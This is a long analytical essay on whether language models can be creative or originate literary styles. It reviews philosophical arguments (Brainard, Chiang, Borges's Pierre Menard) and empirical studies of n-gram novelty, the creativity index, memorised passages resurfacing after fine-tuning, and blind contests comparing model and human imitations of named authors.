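The weakest step in the argument links discovery to motive. People sometimes make new things because they need money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several cases that Gaut has collected. In one, Paul MacCready said he worked on human-powered flight in the 1970s because he needed the prize money to pay his debts. In an experiment, psychology students thought of more creative titles for short stories when offered a reward. Brainard can answer that curiosity need only be part of the motive, and MacCready presumably did want to know whether his machine would fly. This answer makes her condition harder to check as well as harder to refute.

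Brainard was writing about the models of summer 2023, and some of her evidence is out of date. She cites Microsoft researchers who found that GPT-4 had no "inner dialogue", meaning it couldn't work through a problem on something like a scratchpad and criticise its answer before giving it. Many later models do this routinely. She also quotes ChatGPT's statement that it has no preferences. But developers train chatbots in how to talk about themselves, so a chatbot's claim to have or lack preferences is weak evidence either way. Her better point is that a model doesn't pursue anything until someone tells it to. A newer model may work for days and set many smaller goals along the way, but a person usually still gives it the task.

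Brainard also gives the example of a sonnet about cheese that ChatGPT wrote for her. It is funny and praises cheese for the right reasons, but nobody would conclude from it that ChatGPT likes cheese. When a person's work comes from their own values, it reveals something about them, and she thinks this is part of what we admire in it. This is a good reason not to admire ChatGPT for the sonnet, but it doesn't show that the sonnet is bad or unoriginal.

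### Chiang's ten thousand choices

Chiang (2024), in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, argues that art results from making many choices. He estimates that a writer makes roughly ten thousand choices in a ten-thousand-word story. Someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred, and the program has to fill in the rest. He thinks it can either average the choices other writers have made, which produces bland work, or mimic a particular writer, which produces derivative work.

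Chiang compares image generators with cameras. At first photographers seemed to have little to decide, but over time people found that a camera allowed a vast number of choices. He doubts that the same will happen with image generators, because a painter makes far more decisions than would fit into a prompt of a few hundred words. But he allows for exceptions. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than a hundred thousand images with DALL-E 2, revising them repeatedly, to get the twenty he exhibited. Chiang would also call someone an artist if they used tens of thousands of words of instructions to control an image in fine detail. A similar program for novels might need a hundred thousand words of prompts to produce a hundred thousand words of fiction, and he doubts that any company would want to sell it.

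On Chiang's account, someone who reads and judges a thousand pages to find one in a striking new style deserves credit for some useful editing, but not for writing the page. Picking one page out of a thousand takes only about as much information as answering ten yes-or-no questions. Writing a three-hundred-word page takes about three hundred choices by Chiang's count, and each of those is usually between more than two words.

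Chiang doesn't credit the model either, but his claim that it fills in the missing choices by averaging is too simple. A program that samples words picks one option instead of blending them. If half of all writers would put "rain" at some point in a story and the other half "snow", the program writes one or the other. Such choices can add up to a story that nobody has written, in a combination of manners of writing that nobody has used, though this doesn't show that the results are often good.

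Chiang's deeper reason for denying that the model makes choices in the sense he cares about is that language requires an intention to communicate, and ChatGPT has none. It can print "I am happy to see you", but it isn't happy to see anyone. A dog can communicate that it is happy to see you without using words. Chiang compares a chatbot's sentences to the large spots on a butterfly's wings, which birds mistake for a predator's eyes.

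He may be right about all this, but that doesn't settle whether the sentences are new. Chiang uses "new" in a special sense. He says a work needn't be unlike all earlier art, because it is new if you are the one saying it and it comes from your life. An apology can be sincere and valuable even though people have said "I'm sorry" countless times. But every heartfelt pastiche is also new in this sense, so we can't use it to decide whether a style is new.

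Chiang also claims that writing deserves a reader's attention only if someone put effort into it. This is his most direct disagreement with the product view, on which we should read the page first. Wong (2024) replied within a week in *The Atlantic* with *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*. In the subtitle, he grants that AI art is real but adds that it isn't revolutionary.

### Human writers also recombine

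People who defend language models often point out that human writers depend on earlier writing too. Underwood (2021), in *Science fiction hasn’t prepared us to imagine machine learning*, writes that fiction has worked "by rearranging familiar moves" since folk tales. Leslie, in *Why AI will never supplant human novelists*, says that what we call originality comes from combining existing stories, forms and styles in strange new ways. He imagines a novel about a female terrorist in Chicago in 1968 that blends Hilary Mantel, Cormac McCarthy and Dostoevsky, and notes that plenty of real novels draw on more varied sources.

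The parity argument is that if recombination doesn't stop a human writer from being creative, it can't by itself stop a language model. This removes one objection, but it doesn't show that models are creative, because people and models may differ in other ways that matter. Leslie himself rejects the conclusion, calling language models "a giant rear-view mirror" that can only imitate what people have already written. But human novelists also learn from existing books, so reliance on past writing can't be the whole difference.

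Chiang replies to the parity argument with the example of a student who hands in a five-page quotation from a book and explains that it is exactly what she wanted to say. Nobody would say that she drew inspiration from the book. He thinks that a language model does the same, but rewords the quotation until nobody can identify the source. This assumes that each passage has a source, but Chiang's own earlier example, a passage about a lost sock in the style of the Declaration of Independence, had none. Gaut's remarks on learning fit that example better. A child who learns to speak by imitating other people absorbs their vocabulary and grammar and uses them to form new sentences.

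Cohen (2023) gives a better reply in *Can Engineered Writing Ever Be Great?*, which holds that good writing comes from good reading. ChatGPT was trained on an indiscriminate range of text because its makers want it to write about almost anything. People can read only a limited amount, and they choose what they read and think about it in relation to their own lives. Their styles therefore reflect their own odd mix of reading, and a good reader can often tell which writers they have read.

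Someone who read a book of a hundred thousand words every week for fifty years would get through 260 million words, while large language models learn from trillions. But training on so much text needn't lead to an average style. Fine-tuning a model on a small collection of books, or putting a few pages in the prompt, will make some words and constructions much more likely than others. Cohen similarly says that a truly creative model would need to learn from the limited, odd set of texts that one person has read in a lifetime.

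If a person assembles that library, though, it reflects that person's taste, not the model's. Someone could ask the model to pick its own books, and it would produce a list, but whether it had chosen them in Cohen's sense is the same question about agency that divides Brainard from the accommodationists. The answer may not matter much for the resulting prose, since the same books would affect the model the same way whoever picked them.

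The connection between a style and a writer's life is harder to replace. Leslie points out that language models don't know how it feels to walk barefoot on grass. Moller argues that a model can map a style without needing it for anything, whereas a person keeps or drops a phrase because of how it feels. In a story Moller tells, W. H. Auden saw no hope for a young poet with something important to say, but some for one who liked to "hang around words" and overhear them talking to one another.

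One answer is that the training texts include a huge number of people's accounts of their lives. A model can describe grass underfoot because many people have done so. It can't be the first to put an experience into words, which is a disadvantage if new styles come from new kinds of experience. But a new style doesn't always need a new subject. The two passages about Daniel and the last bus describe the same wet walk home in different ways. Cohen and Moller give a plausible account of how people come to have a style and why they stick to it, but they don't show that a style can't arise in any other way.

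### Value for the reader

Another version of the product view is about what makes writing worth reading rather than what makes it creative. Some defenders of machine writing say that good writing makes people think or feel something, and that this happens in the reader. They see no reason why a text should need an intention behind it, since a sunset over a lake can move people without one.

Paul and Stokes also use a sunset as an example, and think it would be nonsense to call one creative. The two claims are compatible, because a sunset can be beautiful without being creative. So someone who thinks only people can be creative can still admit that a page by a language model is moving.

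The objection to the sunset comparison is that readers often want more from a book than from a sunset. Brainard quotes the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro, who thinks stories are in the end about one person telling another how something feels and asking whether it feels the same to them. She also describes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Simon Colton, in which a company's program writes ten thousand different symphonies in an hour. Experts would call any of them a work of genius if a human had composed it, but Colton predicts the classical music world would take little interest.

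That is only a prediction, but it points to a difficulty for anyone who thinks a text's value lies entirely in its effect on the reader, because that effect depends partly on what the reader believes about the author. Sylvia Plath killed herself a month after *The Bell Jar* came out, and many people read the novel differently because they know this. Experimenters can hide the author's identity to find out how readers respond to the words alone, but readers who know who or what wrote the text may respond differently.

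### Borges's Pierre Menard

In *Pierre Menard, Author of Don Quixote*, Borges imagines two works with exactly the same words. Menard, a twentieth-century writer, wants to write *Don Quixote* himself without transcribing it. According to EBSCO's *Pierre Menard, Author of the Quixote by Jorge Luis Borges*, he first plans to become Cervantes by mastering Spanish, going to war against Moors and Turks, and forgetting everything that had happened since 1602. He gives this up and writes from his own experience as a modern author, producing three passages that match Cervantes's in every detail.

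The narrator still finds a vivid contrast in style. Cervantes writes the natural Spanish of his time, while Menard's Spanish is archaic and affected. The narrator dismisses the phrase "mother of truth", used of history, as mere rhetoric in Cervantes but finds it an astounding idea in Menard.

Burrows's Delta between the two versions would be zero, because every word has the same frequency in both. But the narrator has a point about the Spanish, since what sounded natural in Cervantes's day sounds archaic three centuries later. A defender of the product view therefore has to correct the second premise to say that readers judge a text by its words together with when it appeared and what people were writing at the time. This concession is small, because nobody can tell whether a text is new without knowing its date, and a date isn't evidence of anyone's intentions.

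The phrase about history is harder to explain. We can learn from the date what a phrase could have meant at the time, but not whether anybody meant it. Many philosophers hold that a work's aesthetic properties depend partly on its history and cultural setting, and they often cite Menard as support. *Constructive thoughts on Pierre Menard* argues that they need to rethink the example before they can use it. Swirski quotes Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin, who disagree with these philosophers and think that there is exactly one work for each text. If so, Menard has not written a second *Quixote*, and the narrator has only found a new way to read the first. A defender of the product view could say the same about a language model that printed a remark about history and truth today. That answer is consistent, but it credits the reader with the astounding idea.

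*Can Pierre Menard be the author of Don Quixote?* sets out the philosopher Michael Wreen's case that Menard is a peculiar kind of copyist, because he had read the *Quixote* and intended to produce an identical text. Another philosopher has answered that aiming for two texts to coincide, as Menard did, is different from copying.

We can't settle this from the words alone either. Newton and Leibniz both worked out the calculus, and Newton's work was creative even if Leibniz found it first, because Newton didn't take it from him. To tell a copy from a coincidence, we have to know where a text came from. For a language model, this means checking whether the passage was in its training data, which researchers can sometimes do without deciding whether the model has a mind.

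### Who invented a style and where it first appeared

Brainard quotes an example about style from the philosopher Susan Wolf. El Greco painted strangely elongated figures. Wolf thinks that if his eyesight was defective and he couldn't see the elongation, we should stop judging him by how the paintings look to us. But the paintings would be no different. The elongated manner would still be recognisable from one canvas to the next, and other painters could still learn it.

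The same applies to writing. "Creative" can describe a person, a process or a product, but a literary style, as defined at the start, is a way of writing that readers find in texts. It can belong to a whole school or period, so it may have no single inventor. Kant thought that a genius produces exemplary works from which other artists can work out rules. Those artists need the works, but they don't need to know what the genius had in mind.

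A literary historian could therefore agree with Brainard that a language model isn't curious, and with Chiang that it has no intention to communicate, and still find that a style later writers adopted first appeared in the model's output. People might reasonably refuse to say that the model invented the style, but the historian would still have to date it from the model's texts.

Someone could also think that a model has creative ability but hasn't invented a style. A model that reliably wrote good new stories in the style of Henry James would have a creative ability by Pearson and colleagues' standard, even though the style would be more than a century old.

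## How much models copy from the texts they learned from

Researchers can check whether a language model copied a passage by searching for it in the model's training text, or in a large collection of web pages if the training text is secret. They usually search for n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. A bigram has two words and a trigram has three. An n-gram is novel if it doesn't occur in the texts they searched.

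### Counting n-grams by hand

The invented sentence "A cat in possession of a chair is seldom in want of company" shares two phrases with the first sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*. Austen's sentence is about a bachelor "in possession of a good fortune", who everyone assumes is "in want of a wife".

| Length | Also in Austen's sentence | Not in Austen's sentence | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | in possession; possession of; of a; in want; want of | a cat; cat in; a chair; chair is; is seldom; seldom in; of company | 7 of 12 |
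| 3 words | in possession of; possession of a; in want of | a cat in; cat in possession; of a chair; a chair is; chair is seldom; is seldom in; seldom in want; want of company | 8 of 11 |
| 4 words | in possession of a | a cat in possession; cat in possession of; possession of a chair; of a chair is; a chair is seldom; chair is seldom in; is seldom in want; seldom in want of; in want of company | 9 of 10 |
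| 5 words | none | a cat in possession of; cat in possession of a; in possession of a chair; possession of a chair is; of a chair is seldom; a chair is seldom in; chair is seldom in want; is seldom in want of; seldom in want of company | 9 of 9 |

The sentence shares no run of five words with the one it was checked against, so it can't share a longer run either. Anyone who knows the novel will still recognise the sentence as a pastiche. Searching the whole web would probably find more matches than searching one sentence, but an imitator could reword those phrases and keep the style.

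### RAVEN

*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) applied this kind of count to four types of language model. Its tests are called RAVEN, after the Edgar Allan Poe poem whose narrator can't tell whether the bird is repeating a word it once heard or came up with "Nevermore" itself.

Three of the models learned from 103 million words of Wikipedia. The fourth, GPT-2, learned from 7.7 billion words of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The researchers gave each model 1,000 openings of about 500 words, from texts outside its training set, and had it continue each one for about 1,000 words. They compared the results with what the human writers had written next, since people repeat phrases too.

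The models copied short phrases more often than people did. In the Wikipedia test, 6 per cent of the human writers' two-word sequences were novel, compared with 2 to 3 per cent of the models'. For three-word sequences, the figures were 31 per cent for people and 17 to 22 per cent for models. Most of each model's sequences of five or more words were novel, and beyond six words the models copied less than the human writers, presumably because Wikipedia's authors reuse stock sentences when they write about similar subjects.

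The researchers also compared the grammatical trees of sentences, ignoring the words. For Transformer-XL, one of the Wikipedia models, 74 per cent of sentences had a structure that appeared in no training sentence, compared with 76 per cent for human text. For GPT-2 the figure was 64 per cent, slightly above the 61 per cent for human web text. The models were again less novel than humans in small pieces of grammar, such as the pairing of a particular verb with a particular subject. About 13 per cent of these pairings were novel in human Wikipedia text, compared with 7 or 8 per cent in the models' text.

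The models sometimes copied at great length, although they were not mainly pasting stored sentences together. In several cases, GPT-2 produced a passage of more than 1,000 words that appeared in full in its training data. The likely cause is repetition in the training data. For example, the Wikipedia collection has 159 articles about different years of the Boat Race, a rowing competition, and these articles share many sentences. All three Wikipedia models reproduced a 100-word passage that occurs 56 times in the training set.

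GPT-2 also made up words, such as "IKEA-ness" and "Swissified". After an opening that contained "torero", the Spanish word for a bullfighter, it wrote about "tearingros", apparently because it had treated "tore" as a form of "tear". About 96 per cent of its new words were well formed, compared with 99 per cent of the human writers', but it made more mistakes with meaning. For example, it described a "Brazilianism" as an old school English term.

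People can easily overestimate how new a phrase is. McCoy and colleagues searched GPT-2's training data for mistakes like "becomed" and "teached", covering 92 irregular verbs, and found every one. Linguists used to assume that children never hear such mistakes, so a child who says them must have made them up.

The novelty of a model's text also depends on the model's settings. Raising the temperature made the text more novel but reduced its quality, which the researchers estimated by how easily another language model could predict it. This is a rough estimate, particularly for literature, because good prose can be hard to predict. With a suitable cut-off on unlikely words, GPT-2 came close to human web text on both measures.

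### DJ Search and the creativity index

In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2025) suspected that language models seem creative largely because the people who wrote the text on the web were creative. They compared a model to a DJ who mixes other people's recordings, and a skilled author to a composer. To test the idea, they wrote a program called DJ Search, which finds every run of five or more words in a text that also occurs in a huge collection of web pages.

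The sample sentence in Chiang's example of the lost sock shows how the search works. "It becomes necessary for one to separate his garments from their mates" has twelve words, which contain 36 different runs of five words or more. Suppose the only text to search is the Declaration of Independence:

1. The program looks up the first five words, "it becomes necessary for one", and finds them.
2. It adds the sixth word, "to", and finds nothing, because the Declaration continues with "people".
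3. It skips all the longer runs that start at the first word, since each would contain the six words it has just failed to find.
4. It moves the start along by one word and looks up "becomes necessary for one to", then the next five words, and so on to the end.

This takes nine look-ups instead of 36. The difference grows with the length of the text, because the number of runs rises roughly with the square of the word count, while the number of look-ups rises in proportion to the word count.

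If the program doesn't find the exact words, it can look for a close paraphrase in the pages most similar to the text. It ignores words such as "the" and "on" and represents each remaining word by a list of numbers, with similar lists for words with similar meanings. For each word in one phrase, it finds the nearest word in the other phrase, and then it averages the distances. For example, when it compares "the sly old fox slept" with "a cunning old fox slept", three of the four remaining words have exact matches, at a distance of 0. If "sly" and "cunning" are 0.4 apart, the average is 0.1. The program repeats the calculation in the other direction, takes the larger average, and accepts the match if that average is below a fixed threshold.

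The creativity index is calculated from these matches. For a given length L, the "L-uniqueness" of a text, written U with the length as a subscript, is the share of its words that lie outside every matching run of L or more words. The index adds up the values for lengths from 5 to 12:

Creativity index = U₅ + U₆ + … + U₁₂

In the sock sentence, five of the twelve words form a matching run, so U₅ is 7/12, or about 0.58. No run of six or more words matches, so the other seven values are 1. The index is therefore 7.58 out of 8. The sentence about the cat scores the full 8 when the only reference text is Austen's sentence.

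Lu and colleagues compared human writing with the output of five models, including ChatGPT and LLaMA 2 Chat, by searching about 900 million web documents for matching text. If a human text was already online, they excluded pages that copied, quoted or cited it, because otherwise it would have scored zero. When they counted only exact matches, the human writers' index was higher than the models' by 52 per cent for novels, 31 per cent for poems and 115 per cent for speeches, an average of 66 per cent. When they also counted paraphrases, the gap for novels grew to 103 per cent. Telling ChatGPT to "be bold and creative" made almost no difference.

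The human texts were published novels, popular poems and famous speeches, so the comparison is only with successful writers. Among books, classic literature scored 22 per cent higher than popular young adult fiction and 14 per cent higher than books published in 2023. But the researchers point out that some classics are in older English, which is harder to match with modern web pages. An old-fashioned style can therefore make a book seem more original on the index.

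They also compared three models before and after preference training. The index fell by 30 per cent on average when only exact matches counted, but by 9 per cent when paraphrases counted too. The researchers suggest that the models had settled on phrasings that people tend to prefer.

The size of these gaps depends on how one sets up the index. A different team, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), tested it on film plots by people and by language models in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*. They averaged the values instead of adding them, so the highest possible score was 1. With runs of 5 to 7 words, people scored 0.72 and models 0.53. With runs of 5 to 11 words, the scores were 0.87 and 0.78. The gap narrowed because most long runs of words are novel no matter who writes them, so each extra length adds a value near 1 to both averages. Searching a different collection of texts roughly halved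 the gap.

The same team found that unconventional solutions to practical problems scored almost the same on the index as conventional ones (0.76 and 0.75). The index measures only wording, and a new idea can be expressed in ordinary words.

### Whether readers find novel wording creative

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to read short passages of fiction closely. In the main study, half the passages came from the *New Yorker* and half from two models whose training data is public. The writers judged whether each expression made sense by itself, fitted its context and was original. An expression counted as creative if it met all three criteria. The researchers separately calculated how unusual each expression's wording was compared with the training data.

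The odds that a writer judged an expression creative roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in how unusual its wording was. Even so, about 91 per cent of the judgements on the most unusual quarter of expressions did not find them creative. This partly reflects how rarely the writers found any expression original, which they did in only 7 per cent of their judgements. It is more telling that a quarter of the creative expressions had less unusual wording than average. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which uses only common words but, according to one of the writers, shows the narrator's emotional disconnection.

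Novel wording can also be wrong for its context. GPT-5 wrote of someone who said morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", and a writer judged that the phrase didn't fit. In the two models with public training data, more unusual expressions were less likely to fit, a pattern that didn't appear in the human passages. A person may have a reason for choosing an odd phrase, while a model that samples words sometimes produces one by chance. The odds that an expression by GPT-5 or Claude 4.1 was creative were about half those for the human writers. However, this comparison used only five passages from each model, and both models have since had several successors.

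*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) tested whether the creativity index matches readers' judgments. Readers rated 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit and 100 by newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without knowing who or what had written them. The correlation between a story's index and its rating for creativity was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

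The index had done better in earlier tests. Lu, Sclar and colleagues found that it had a correlation of 0.60 with experts' judgements of "originality in thought" across 48 stories, some by professional authors and some by models. Saakyan and colleagues found that it helped predict whether experts would prefer a trained writer's imitation of a famous author or a model's. But if experts prefer the human texts, anything that distinguishes people from models will predict their preferences, whether or not it measures creativity. Tutone and colleagues' readers rated the two groups almost equally, at 3.16 out of 5 for people and 3.27 for models, so the index could not predict their ratings just by distinguishing people from models.

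### New wording and new styles

If a thorough search finds only short matches, the text is new. That is enough to refute the claim that language models only copy text, at least for most of what they write. It doesn't show that the style is new, because two texts in the same style may share no long run of words, as with the sentence about the cat or any good pastiche.

New sentence structures don't show that a model has invented a style either. In the RAVEN tests, about three-quarters of the human-written Wikipedia sentences had a structure that was not in the training set, yet Wikipedia's articles share one of the most recognisable styles on the web.

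The count can also be wrong in the other direction. In the plain version of Daniel's walk home, phrases like "for a while" and "and then he walked" are probably all over the web. A writer could build a distinctive style from phrases that everybody uses, but each long match would lower its score on a creativity index. A style also has to recur, but McCoy and colleagues counted a phrase as copied even if it had appeared only earlier in the same text, so a refrain would lower the score.

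Someone looking for a new style would have to compare habits across several texts, as Burrows's Delta does with common words. A novelty count scores each text separately, so a model could write the same novel sentence a thousand times and score well each time, even though an imitator could learn only that one sentence from its output.

### Copied passages after fine-tuning

A common way to make a model write like a particular author is to fine-tune it on that author's books. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) that this can also make the model reproduce passages it memorised in its original training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on novels, then tested them on 81 copyrighted books not in the fine-tuning data.

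Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7 per cent of an average test book in runs of five words or more, and no run was longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning, the models reproduced up to 85 or 90 per cent of some books, and the longest runs exceeded 460 words. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced passages by more than thirty other authors. They can't have learned those passages from Murakami, so they must have stored them earlier. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels had a similar effect, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories had a much smaller one. The researchers think that real books reactivate the memorised text because those books were already in the models' training data.

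Chatbot training seems to hide this material without removing it. The base version of one Llama model, which had learned only to predict text, reproduced up to 92 per cent of a book. The chat version reproduced between 10 and 25 per cent, and fine-tuning raised this to between 50 and 80 per cent.

These percentages measure how much of a book someone can recover by combining a hundred attempts at each passage, not how much of a typical page a model copies. A word counts if any attempt reproduces it in a long enough run. For models fine-tuned on a different author's books, 77 per cent of the recovered words were in runs of five to nine words, and about 6 per cent were in runs of fifty or more. Runs of five words can occur by chance, but in the researchers' controls, chance matches were well below the totals they found.

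The study also shows that measures that search only the web can miss copied text. Liu and colleagues searched two collections of web pages for the longest copied runs from each book and found no exact match for about 61 per cent. A creativity index based on those pages would treat these runs as new, even though a novelist had written them. Of the 81 books, 80 were in pirated collections of the kind that some companies have used for training.

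People who fine-tune a model to get an author's style may therefore get some of the author's sentences without knowing it. The copied text can come from a different part of a book than the one they asked for, if the two scenes are similar. Before crediting a model with a good imitation, a judge should check the output against all of the author's books, including any not used in the fine-tuning.

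## Imitations of named authors and what blind readers preferred

Someone who wants a language model to write like Hemingway can paste some of his pages into the prompt or fine-tune the model on his books. In a 2025 contest, trained writers and several language models imitated famous authors, and expert readers compared the results without knowing who had written what. The readers clearly preferred the human writers' imitations to those of models that were only prompted, but they preferred a fine-tuned model's imitations to the human writers'.

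### Prompting and fine-tuning

Sample pages in a prompt change the probabilities of the words that follow without changing the model's weights. After the plain account of Daniel's walk in the rain, a model continuing a sentence that begins "He walked home" might give a full stop a probability of 0.5 and a comma 0.1. After the ornate account, it might reverse those probabilities. A passage of 400 words contains hundreds of such choices. The effect disappears if the user starts again without the samples.

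Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The program checks what probability the model gave to each word in passages by the author. The penalty for each word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.3 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average penalty. A habit that appears on every page, such as short sentences, affects the average thousands of times, while a phrase the author used once affects it only once. Fine-tuning therefore favours habits, though it can also make the model reproduce whole passages it memorised earlier.

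Even a small language model trained only on one author's books picks up some of that author's style. It predicts unseen text by that author better than text by other authors. Such models have helped confirm that Ruth Plumly Thompson wrote the fifteenth Oz book, which was first published under L. Frank Baum's name.

### How models represent style

A language model represents each token of text as a list of numbers called an embedding. At first, the embedding depends only on the token itself. Each layer then mixes in information about the tokens before it, so the last token's embedding becomes a summary of the whole passage. In *What's in a prompt*, Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025) collected these summaries from a small model with about a billion weights. They trained a simple classifier to tell from one summary which of two novels a passage came from. With George Eliot's *Silas Marner*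 and Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*, it was right more than 90 per cent of the time if the passages weren't too short and the embeddings came from the deeper layers.

The classifier could have been detecting each novel's subject instead of its style. To check, the researchers trained another classifier on thirteen books. It often confused books by the same author, even when their subjects differed. The confusion rate was about 45 per cent between Woolf's *Night and Day* and *The Voyage Out*, but about 2 per cent between her novels and other authors'. The rate was only about 7 per cent between Melville's *Moby Dick* and *Pierre*, so the pattern doesn't hold for every author. The researchers also had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write fiction in a nineteenth-century style on the same six topics, and a classifier could still distinguish the two models' writing.

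Shuffling the words in each passage barely changed the classifier's score, which stayed at or above 92 per cent. This suggests that vocabulary alone can separate two novels, as Burrows's Delta does with common words. Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the inner music*, also found that language models can identify the characteristics of surprisingly short literary passages, but word order was extremely important in their tests. Both results can be right if vocabulary is enough to distinguish Eliot from Woolf but not for harder cases.

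Recognising a style is also easier than writing in it. Many readers who can identify Henry James from a single page could never write a convincing page of James. The 2025 contest suggests a similar gap in GPT-4o. Expert readers thought it imitated authors poorly when given twenty samples in the prompt, but well after fine-tuning.

### The contest with trained writers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. Together, the writers imitated 50 authors, including Ernest Hemingway, Virginia Woolf, Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each author, a writer received twenty excerpts, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of a real passage. The writer then wrote a version of that passage in the author's style, in up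 to 450 words. The writers had no time limit and earned $75 for each piece.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all leading models of 2024, received the same instructions. The researchers then ran a second contest with GPT-4o alone, fine-tuning a separate copy for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o summarise each passage. They trained each copy to write the passages from their summaries, leaving out the passage it would later have to imitate.

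The 28 writers also acted as judges, alongside 516 general readers with college degrees, but never judged their own work. To judge quality, participants read two excerpts and chose the better one. To judge style, they also read the original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style and voice.

The study gives its results as odds ratios, which can make the preferences look stronger than they were. When judging style, the trained writers chose the fine-tuned model's excerpt 74 per cent of the time, which is less than three to one, but the odds ratio was 8.16. This ratio divides the odds of choosing the machine's excerpt (about 2.86 to 1) by the odds of choosing the human's (1 to 2.86), which gives 2.86 squared, or about 8.2. The percentages for the prompted models come from reversing this calculation. The table shows how often readers chose the machine's excerpt, with the odds ratios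 in brackets.

| Question and readers | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Closer in style, trained writers | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| Closer in style, general readers | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |
| Better written, trained writers | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| Better written, general readers | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' judgements of both quality and style. General readers already preferred the prompted models' writing and saw no difference in style, and fine-tuning shifted their judgements further in the models' favour. But they hardly agreed with one another about the quality of the prompted excerpts. They scored 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, while the trained writers scored 0.41. The general readers' 57 per cent is therefore an average of very different preferences.

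In a *New Yorker* essay about the project, Vauhini Vara gives an example from Han Kang's *The White Book*, in which a mother mutters "For God's sake don't die" over and over as her newborn baby is dying. One prompted version was "'Live,' she murmured, a chant that carried the weight of her being." The fine-tuned model wrote "Live, please live. Go on living and become my son." This version avoids the abstract phrase about the weight of her being and adds a detail about the mother's hopes that is not in Han's line. Han writes in Korean, and the researchers used a single translator's versions of her books, so the style the model learned is partly the translator's.

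Fine-tuning probably helped in part by removing habits that expert readers dislike in chatbots. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, identified 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the trained writers tended to like an excerpt less the more likely Pangram rated it to be machine-written. Clichés accounted for about 16 per cent of this link before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards. Across the 30 authors, readers' preference for the machine had almost nothing to do with how much of an author's text was available for fine-tuning, although Tony Tulathimutte had published two books and Haruki Murakami more than twenty. Readers of both kinds taken together preferred the machine's style for 29 of the 30 authors and its writing for 28.

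### How far the contest can be trusted

The result for style is strong, but the trained writers' preference for the fine-tuned model's writing is less certain. The 58 per cent figure comes from 270 judgements, and the study's margin of error runs from about 52 to 63 per cent. The study also used only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, one for each author, and compared each with three human excerpts.

The researchers also ran the fine-tuned excerpts through GPT-4o again to correct grammar, awkward phrases and logical slips. If an excerpt copied the original or left out part of the summary, they generated another. They describe no similar editing of the human excerpts. These steps are reasonable for testing what somebody could produce with a fine-tuned model, but they make the comparison with human writers less even.

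Imitation was also an unusual task for the human writers, because a graduate writing programme teaches people to develop their own work. A trained writer who loses to a machine at imitating Rushdie could still write a better story in their own style. Everyone received a summary of the passage, so neither the people nor the models had to decide what should happen in it. Newer versions of all the models have since been released, so the poor results of prompting may not apply to current ones.

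Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared costs. Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The writers in the study would have earned about $25,000 for a finished manuscript of that length, roughly three hundred times the median. The model's output is raw text, though, and the researchers point out that the comparison leaves out the work of turning hundreds of short excerpts into a coherent novel.

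A larger but less controlled test produced a result similar to that for general readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 people took a *New York Times* quiz in 2026 that compared passages by people and by AI, and 54 per cent preferred the AI passages.

### Detecting imitations

Readers may find an imitation convincing even though a computer can easily tell it from the original. Gabi Kirilloff and Claudia Carroll, literary scholars at Washington University in St. Louis, had ChatGPT write in the styles of ten popular, mostly nineteenth-century authors, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens, Charlotte Brontë, Mark Twain and Bram Stoker. Their team then trained a classifier on 207 features, such as sentence length and word frequency, to tell real passages from imitations. The best version was right 99 per cent of the time across more than 40,000 texts, according to WashU's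 *ChatGPT struggles to imitate famous authors*.

Twain was the exception. The classifier mistook ChatGPT's imitations for his own writing far more often than it did with any other author. Kirilloff and Carroll suggest that this is because the web contains so much writing about Austen, Brontë and Dickens by other people, including fan fiction, reviews and modern retellings. Most of the online text connected with Twain is by Twain. If they are right, a model learns an author's style better from a small amount of the author's own text than from a larger amount mixed with other people's. That would also fit the success of fine-tuning on only the author's own books, but Kirilloff and Carroll had not yet tested their theory.

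The 99 per cent figure is hard to interpret without a human comparison. A classifier with 207 features might separate a skilled human parodist from Dickens just as easily, since no parodist controls how often they write "of" or "which". The experiment also used only prompting, not fine-tuning. Pangram missed nearly all of the fine-tuned excerpts in the 2025 contest, but it looks for signs of machine writing in general, which is harder than training a classifier to tell one author's real pages from imitations of them.

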